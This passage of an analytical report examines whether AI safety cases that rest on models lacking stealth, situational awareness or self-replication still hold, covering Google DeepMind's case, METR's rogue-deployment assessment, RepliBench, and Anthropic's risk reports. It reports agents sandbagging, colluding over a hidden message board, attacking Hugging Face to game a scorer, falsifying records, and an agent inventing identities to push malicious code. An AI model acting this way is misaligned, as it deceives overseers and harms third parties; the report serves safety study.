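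The awareness results were clearer, but they still leave statistical uncertainty. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 6%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 50 attempts less than one time in ten, but it would succeed about 50 times if a company gave it a thousand opportunities. Whether this matters depends on how many of the roughly 950 failures somebody would notice.

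### The external review

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. The six team members came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety cases that requires each claim to have an explicit argument and evidence. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", doubts that would undo a claim if justified. The team also drew up its own list of routes to severe harm and built three counter-cases against the argument.

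The stealth premise in the diagram is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the evidence listed for it is "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. Besides the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, they mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 through a trader's unauthorised positions. This case is closer to scheming, since the trader deliberately concealed his positions. It shows that an insider can do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage under ordinary oversight, but it doesn't show how unusual this trader's skill at concealment was.

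The reviewers also doubt that AI agents are enough like employees for the comparison to hold. Agents act faster, can run as many copies that share the same weaknesses, and produce more work than people can check. An agent could also chain together file reads, configuration changes and requests to other programs, each harmless on its own, until it had access that nobody meant to give it. Such an agent would need less stealth than a human insider because there would be no single suspicious act to hide. If this is right, Google's stealth threshold was too high from the start.

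**The awareness premise.** According to the reviewers, the works that Phuong and colleagues cite show that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. A company's software can also supply some of this awareness by giving the model internal documents, a memory of earlier sessions and a description of the systems it is working on. Google tested the model without most of this. The model is one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram of a deployed AI system.

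The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim it supports were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do what the tests asked, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. Only two of the stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading the monitor, provided meaningful evidence. The eleven awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones, and a model that understood its situation might still fail them because it used tools poorly or lacked persistence.

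Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, and in another paper from the same year Google DeepMind wrote that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers therefore had to choose a definition, using thresholds of $1 billion in losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. Forecasting when the argument will stop holding also requires a definition, because a lower threshold could include routes to harm that require less ability. Google's case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro's "immediate successors" within four months, which would be until about September 2025. The reviewers called this limit informal, and the case did not specify any measurable result that would end it sooner.

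The reviewers held Google to a demanding standard, noting that safety engineers often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot do. By the same calculation as for the 50 trials, it would take about three billion trials without a failure. This objection applies to relying on tests of any AI model, and the reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Some of their routes to harm also don't involve scheming, such as an employee mistakenly giving an agent far too much access. These count more against the diagram, whose top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, than against the narrower argument in the text. The objection to the employee comparison is more serious because the narrower argument also depends on that comparison.

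Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or regarded it as research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. The safety case may therefore have influenced the release decision less than its wording suggests.

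### How later Gemini models scored

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeats the argument for the next generation, restating the first premise and reporting new results on the same tests. Google used these results alongside those from separate tests of AI research skill, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored substantially below the alert threshold.

| Model | Situational awareness tests | Stealth tests | Google's conclusion |
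|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no success on 8 of 11 | "moderate" | neither level reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | solved 3 of 11 | solved 1 of 4 | neither level reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | gains on misalignment tests, no figures | gains on misalignment tests, no figures | too inconsistent to qualify |

The table shows little growth in awareness between the first two models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also succeeded at least once on three tests. But Google may not have counted a test as solved on the basis of a single success in 50 trials, so the similar numbers could hide a large improvement. The stealth results are also hard to compare, because Google refers to five tests but reports a score out of four.

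The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for the new model over Gemini 3 Pro, some of them impressive, on its tests of AI research and misalignment. Google published no details and said the model was too inconsistent to qualify. As with METR's 50% success rate, how reassuring that inconsistency is depends on whether a single failure would expose the model.

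None of this provides a growth rate, because a count of solved tests, unlike a time horizon, has no unit that can double. The tests are also too similar for the count to show much about how far a model is from being dangerous. Google's method was to retest at intervals, which can show that a model has reached a given level but does little to forecast when one will.

Some independent evidence suggested that models lacked stealth in 2025. In August, METR researchers repeated a Google DeepMind study of monitoring and found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. By October, METR had found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although harder hidden tasks were easier to detect.

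### Growing awareness of tests

A model that does badly on Google's configuration puzzles can still be good at recognising a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a tool called Gram, which places Gemini models in simulated work settings and looks for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when Gram was more adversarial. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised a scenario as a test, and typically behaved more safely when they did, though recognising it occasionally led them to misbehave.

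Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A single run cannot establish an industry-wide trend, but it shows that this ability can grow tenfold during one model's training. Test results from an early version may therefore be a poor guide to the finished model.

METR's November 2026 study provides the broadest recent evidence that models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests. In it, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests, which examine what it can do. Models often told the two kinds apart by noticing that the environment looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to misbehave.

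A model that behaved well only under observation would need to tell tests from real work, which is a different skill from telling two kinds of test apart. A model that failed capability tests on purpose would also have to know which abilities worried the evaluators. But the study does show that models notice the artificial features that many tests share. Google's stealth and awareness tests may be especially easy to recognise. Although they measure ability, they place a model where it could break a rule or change its own settings, so they look a lot like honeypots.

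### What evaluation awareness does to the argument

A model that recognises a test must know something about how developers test models and apply that knowledge to its present situation. These abilities are parts of the first two components of situational awareness as Phuong and colleagues define it. A model that also changes its behaviour as a result, as Gemini models have done, is using what it knows, whatever its purpose. A developer would struggle to argue that such a model lacks even basic situational awareness, although the model might still not understand its oversight well enough to escape it.

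Google DeepMind's argument requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, situational awareness or stealth, so it could still hold for a model that has situational awareness. The developer would then have to rely entirely on the claim that the model lacks stealth. The evidence for that claim is that the model failed stealth tests, but a model that can recognise tests may have failed them for reasons other than inability.

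A model could fail the tests by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers object that they took no measures against it and still treated the results as reliable. A well-behaved model could also fail if it worked out that it had been put in a position to change its own settings, suspected a honeypot and left the file alone. Google's test would record the same failure for a model that never thought of changing the file. A model trained to be more cautious could therefore score lower on these tests while becoming more aware of its situation.

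The two claims, no situational awareness and no top-level stealth, are thus not independent safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being wrong about each. If the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 4%. But a model that does have situational awareness may be failing the stealth tests on purpose. If that raises the chance of error about stealth to 50%, the chance of being wrong about both becomes 10%. Any link of this kind makes the argument weaker than it looks.

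In May 2025 there were two reasonable answers to the worry that Gemini 2.5 Pro was hiding its situational awareness. First, a model needs considerable situational awareness to hide it, and one would expect earlier models to show some before any learned to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results fitted a simpler explanation, that the model was not very good at these tasks. Second, evaluators could read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Both answers become less convincing as models that openly discuss being tested become common, because the expected early signs of awareness have then already appeared.

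Reading a model's reasoning still helps, provided that the model cannot control what appears in it. In April 2026, METR reported giving four models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their visible reasoning. Their average success at controlling it on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A developer might accidentally produce a similar increase while training a model to follow instructions better.

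METR's time-horizon argument became hard to sustain because models passed too many of the tests. Google's tests had not reached that point with Gemini 3 Pro, which failed eight of the eleven awareness tests. But tests can stop being useful for ruling out a capability well before models pass most of them, once evaluators can't tell whether a model failed because it was unable to do the task or because it didn't try. Harder tests would not solve this problem. Evaluators would have to make their tests look more like real work, or get better at making models try, for example by training them on the tasks before testing.

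### Whether Google still relies on the argument

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, changed how the argument fits into Google's rules. Stealth and situational awareness now form a "tracked capability level", a category for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of ability than severe risks do. The older misalignment levels were illustrations with no criteria for accepting risk, but the new level has consequences. Google published the framework ten days before the date on the external review, so it was not a reply to the published criticism.

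An inability argument still applies below the tracked level. The framework treats a model that has reached none of its levels as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google has to show either that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. It also has to judge that security around the model is adequate. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Google would move from an inability argument to one based on control or trustworthiness. Google has to assess safeguards or propensities for external release and high-risk internal use but not for further development, so it could keep training a model that has reached the level without such an assessment.

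The argument has worked less well outside Google. In the August 2026 paper, Barrett and Bloomfield from the review and their co-authors tried to reuse it for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Google's argument assumed Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Its threshold for severe harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which considered a $10 million loss or a single death unacceptable. The team kept the inability argument alongside physical limits on the robots and checks on the code, but expected to remove it from any future version of their RobotCorp case.

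They predict more broadly that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable for the most capable frontier systems", citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Two of them had also worked on the review, so this is not independent confirmation of its findings, though the attack is new evidence. Anthropic continued to argue in 2026 that its models lacked covert capabilities.

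It is unclear whether Google relied on the argument for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. The April framework would allow the argument if Argon had not reached the tracked level. If Argon had reached it, Google could use evidence about the model's propensities, but that evidence comes largely from alignment tests, and METR found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise such tests.

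## Whether agents could run without permission: METR's early 2026 assessment and the incidents that followed

Google DeepMind's stealth tests measured whether a model could hide what it was doing. Concealment is most dangerous in a model that could also keep itself running after its operators wanted it to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, measures the individual skills a model would need to keep itself running. In early 2026 METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could already run without anyone's permission, and concluded that they could, but only on a small scale. Four months after METR's assessment window closed, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

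### The UK institute's tests of self-replication

AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations of self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI worked backwards from the feared outcome, adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that breaks an accident down into the failures that together cause it. It arrived at four abilities that a model would need:

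- getting its own weights out of a controlled environment
- obtaining the money or computing power to run copies
- installing itself on new machines
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods

This is a conjunction, as in the invented company example. AISI designed the tests to support inability arguments, reasoning that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate. It did not claim that passing them all shows a model can replicate. The tests cover the components one at a time, so a model could pass every one and still fail to combine them.

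AISI ran the tests on seven models in the first half of 2025. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, the number fell to nine. No model passed a simulated version of the identity check that financial companies run on new customers, though AISI expected better image generation to change that soon.

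For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. A model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tests simplify those steps, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

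The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore a poor guide to when the inability argument will end. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would have about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of passing all four on one attempt. But AISI's 60% is an average over tests models find easy and tests they find hard, and replication depends on the hardest. Models could become perfect at renting servers, which would raise the average considerably, without the inability argument ending any sooner.

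Some of the failures may also have had causes other than inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, end runs early, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing the environment was simulated. When AISI later searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests, it found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

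RepliBench also assumes that the model has to obtain everything for itself. A model that works for its own developer has much less to obtain, because its weights are already running on the company's machines and it may have access to an employee's account and computing budget. To run without permission there, it mainly needs persistence, one of the two abilities at which models did worst.

### Means, motive and opportunity

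METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the danger of such deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than a single model at its release so that it could repeat the exercise at intervals.

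METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed against the company's safeguards).

**Motive.** METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might still start a small rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as getting more computing power to finish its work.

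**Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that its quality varied and that it could fail. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model defeated the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes. This matters because the most capable models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, where monitors could read it.

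**Means.** Agents were strong wherever they could cheaply check their own progress, as they can when rebuilding a program or looking for security flaws. On work of this kind, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives figures for both sides:

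- The most capable models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.
- The researcher inside Anthropic wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting around the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were which.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing.

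The test of plans is the most relevant to rogue deployment inside a company. A model that cannot recognise a good plan will probably do even worse at inventing its own. But the test had only 32 plans, all about one company's monitoring, and a model with some modest ability could also score near chance. The failure to earn money is reassuring about a model that has escaped to the internet and has to pay for servers, but much less so about one that is using its developer's computers for free.

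METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them "highly robust". According to 80,000 Hours, "small" means that the deployment uses roughly as much computing power as the employee in charge of the agent could use, and is hidden from that employee's casual oversight.

METR acknowledged that the arrangement had not given it full independence. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and could redact what they had shared. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It said the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report stated otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this and on many of the judgements behind its use of the word "robust".

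### The inability claim that remained

By March 2026, METR no longer claimed that agents could not run without permission. It still made a narrower inability claim, which Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes in full. METR claimed that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

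Both parts assume that the company looks for rogue agents and tries to stop them, so METR's claim is partly a control argument, as Google DeepMind's was.

METR also wrote that it expected "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months", and the full report made this conditional on companies not improving their alignment, security and monitoring. METR did not specify how many agents would make a deployment significant, or how many days it would have to last to count as robust. Later events can therefore be more or less consistent with the forecast, but they cannot confirm or refute it in the way that a new measurement could confirm or refute one of METR's time-horizon forecasts.

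### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI began a round of hacking tests called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

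In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

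During the attack, the agents divided up the work, offered one another expertise and developed conventions for claiming or halting a task. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others delegated parts of the assignments they received. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

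Inability arguments usually rest on measures of one agent at a time, such as METR's time horizon and AISI's success rates on self-replication tasks. If a thousand mediocre planners can share what they learn, they are more dangerous together than their individual abilities would indicate. These evaluations had mostly left out cooperation between agents, so inability arguments may stop holding earlier than the results suggest.

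The agents' network also outlasted a single run. OpenAI traced the first message to 12 May, during training. In early July, the agents' heavy use of a shared service caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages. Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July. This recovery doesn't show that the network could withstand a deliberate shutdown, because the people who rebuilt the service did not know the message board existed. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

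Even so, the network was not quite a rogue deployment by METR's definition. OpenAI had started these agents, so they were running with permission, though nobody had permitted what they were doing. They also depended on OpenAI's runs to exist. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and the attack on Hugging Face soon dwindled. METR could not find out why they stopped. A robust deployment would have needed some way to replace the stopped agents.

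### What the attack does not show

One limit of the evidence is that OpenAI had left some of its safeguards off during these tests, including the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. The first may also benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI had used its own investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour.

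An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the right tests for it are run with safeguards off. OpenAI's findings about monitoring are evidence for a control argument instead, but they also bear on METR's narrower claim, because that claim assumes the company is trying to stop its agents.

Another limit is that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test, with no sign of a plan to escape or gain lasting power. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI and METR describe the cheating differently. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions online. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce correct answers, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that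 they could fool it.

The agents also wrongly thought that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, and spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not included. This fits METR's finding from March that agents are bad at working out what an opponent will do. It is unclear how reassuring this weakness is, since the same agents got into dozens of real servers along the way.

The attack provides the least evidence about stealth, the ability on which METR's remaining claim most depends. The agents were conspicuous enough to cause an outage, but they had little reason to avoid attention from people, so their discovery doesn't show that they were unable to hide. They did put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only in small and obvious trials. They were trying to fool the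 automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

### Anthropic's incidents and the UK institute's 122 runs

The summer's other incidents involved fewer agents and, in most cases, no escape. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had mistakenly given the models internet access. OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving Irregular, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own.

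Anthropic's three breaches are good evidence that models can break into real organisations as well as practice targets. They are weak evidence about whether models can escape a restricted environment, because the models did not have to, and they are no evidence about whether models can keep a deployment running. Transformer's most relevant finding for METR's claim is that, in every incident it compared, including the attack on Hugging Face, the people involved took at least several days to detect the behaviour, and in some cases weeks or months.

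On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a single cybersecurity exercise, run 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Such actions occurred in about one in five of the Mythos 5 runs and one in 35 of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

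In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

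This incident comes closer to METR's idea of robustness than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the agent reacted to scrutiny by trying to cover its tracks, though too clumsily to fool people. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, as METR's claim would predict.

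AISI had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. However, agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

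AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This seriously limits estimates of how often models would choose to deceive people. It matters less for an inability argument, because an agent that writes a convincing false identity when it thinks it is playing a game could write the same one when it knows the people are real.

### Whether the claim survives

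None of these incidents directly contradicts METR's claim, because no agents are known to have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or outlasted a determined attempt to stop them. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day of the security alert that led to its investigation, and connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

But the claim offers no protection until an investigation begins. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company was not looking for the agents during the 68 days between the first message and the alert.

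OpenAI has since tried to shorten that interval. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If these measures work, METR's claim would be more useful because investigations would start sooner, but the protection would come mostly from the monitoring.

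METR's forecast about agents' means has held up fairly well. In March, agents could run a small unauthorised operation. In July, hundreds of them kept a joint one going for days, broke into two companies' systems and falsified some of their own records. Some of the difference comes from unusual conditions, because the agents behind most of the activity had used an extremely large amount of reasoning on tasks they could not solve. METR's forecast about concealment from people is still untested.

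Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it on the main model behind the attack. METR could not run that model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers did not have access to it either. METR therefore could not test, for example, whether the model could tell good plans for evading monitoring from bad ones. The period METR investigated also ended on 13 July, so it left out the six days in which agents gained control of a cluster inside OpenAI, which was probably the closest the incident came to a robust rogue deployment.

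Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in late August that frontier agents would likely be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment within an AI company in six months. If she is right, developers will lose the incapability argument around the end of February 2027. This is her personal view, not METR's, and she gave no calculation for it. The forecast implies that she thought agents still lacked this ability in August, even after she had read the transcripts. She also thought the agents in the attack could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer.

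Given her view and METR's earlier tests, the inability claim may still be true, but the published evidence no longer supports it. METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by the end of November. Its November study of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was about the speed of research instead. Anyone who repeats the inability claim in December 2026 is relying on an assessment of the models that companies were using in mid-March. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown more than fourfold since then.

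## Anthropic's argument that its models lack covert capabilities

METR's claim that agents could not hide a large deployment applied to four companies. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own models in the risk reports it has published since 2025, arguing that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to do harm without its developer noticing. Anthropic still made this claim in August 2026, but by then it had raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

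### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) finalized a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. The report was practice for those Anthropic expected to need once a model crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so no company decision formally depended on the result.

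Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Opus 4 or its successor, Opus 4.1, taking misaligned actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This was partly because it was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Anthropic didn't think these reasons were enough on their own, so it also assessed the model's abilities, its propensities and the chance of detection for each likely route to harm.

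The inability part of this argument was strongest for harms that require a long covert effort, such as weakening a safety project over several months. It was much less reassuring about single harmful acts, such as deleting a set of test results or leaving one flaw in a program, because these require no sustained plan and give the model few chances to make a revealing mistake. For such acts, Anthropic had to rely more on evidence that the model was not inclined to cause harm and that somebody would notice.

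In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating after reviewing drafts with and without the company's redactions. But it warned that its review practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. Its agreement therefore depended on Anthropic supplying accurate information.

The pilot conclusion covered the two existing models and future models within a specified scope. It therefore had no clear end date, like METR's assurance about models slightly better than GPT-5.

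### How inability supported the alignment evidence for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, kept the rating of "very low but not negligible". Anthropic made three claims about the model itself:

1. Experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations in which it looks for misaligned behaviour, had found no such goals.
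3. The model was unable to undermine that assessment.

The first two are claims about alignment. The third is an inability claim, but it is narrower than the one in the pilot report because it concerns only the model's ability to deceive its assessors. In Balesni and colleagues' formula, Anthropic was using this inability to support its estimate of the middle factor, the chance that the model would scheme if it could. A model that could recognize the assessment and behave well throughout would pass whatever its goals were, so the second claim would then be very weak evidence of alignment.

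Anthropic based the third claim partly on Opus 4.6 not being very reliable on complex tasks. This is a good argument that the model could not keep up a pretence everywhere, since it would have to avoid mistakes across thousands of tests and ordinary conversations. The argument is weaker if the model only has to behave well when a situation looks like a test.

Anthropic's own results also showed that its models were getting better at acting covertly. SmarterX, a firm that writes about AI for businesses, quotes Anthropic as finding Opus 4.6 "significantly stronger than prior models" at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. This was evidence that the margin of safety was shrinking, though it does not contradict the third claim, because hiding one side task is easier than hiding a goal from every test.

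METR again agreed with Anthropic's rating. It could read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and it drew on its own measurement of the model's time horizon. According to METR, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft review by its internal stress-testing team. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions.

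### Three covert abilities and one set of scores

In April 2026 Anthropic examined the relevant abilities separately for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes sections on three of them:

- **Opaque reasoning**, or thinking through a problem without writing the steps where people can read them.
- **Secret keeping**, or not revealing a hidden aim.
- **Careful and decisive action**, or recognising a good opportunity and using it without a mistake.

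A long scheme inside a company would probably need all three abilities. A model that could keep a secret but had to write out its plans would reveal itself to anyone who read them. But general improvements in a model would probably strengthen all three together.

One test of these abilities is SHADE-Arena. Each task pairs an ordinary job with a harmful side task, and evaluators instruct the model to finish both without looking suspicious to a monitor. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of third-party notes on Mythos Preview's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), puts the model's success rate at about 4% to 5% under realistic settings, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model.

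According to the notes, the models all performed about equally well when they had little room to reason or when the monitor could not see their reasoning. With more room, the older models gave the side task away in their visible reasoning more often than Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came mostly from keeping the side task secret rather than from greater skill at the side tasks.

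A success rate of one in twenty makes sabotage a bad gamble for a model that loses everything if it is caught. But the model succeeds only if it finishes the main job, finishes the side task and avoids suspicion, and the overall success rate does not show how often it failed because the side task was too hard. A model that failed mainly for that reason would improve quickly as its general ability grew.

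Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low.

### Claim 1 in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July. The section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no current plans to release it externally.

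Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Because the claim is about "strong" capabilities, it is compatible with a model having some covert ability, as Mythos Preview did when it scored 4% to 5% on SHADE-Arena. The word "unlikely" makes it a claim about probability. Unlike Google DeepMind's premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth or situational awareness, which was either true or false, Claim 1 is one that Anthropic could become steadily less sure of and still make for some time. To give it an end date, a forecaster therefore has to choose the level of doubt at which it is no longer useful.

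Anthropic's rating of the overall risk rose in August, as the table shows.

| Anthropic's report | Main models | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| Risk update, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | low |

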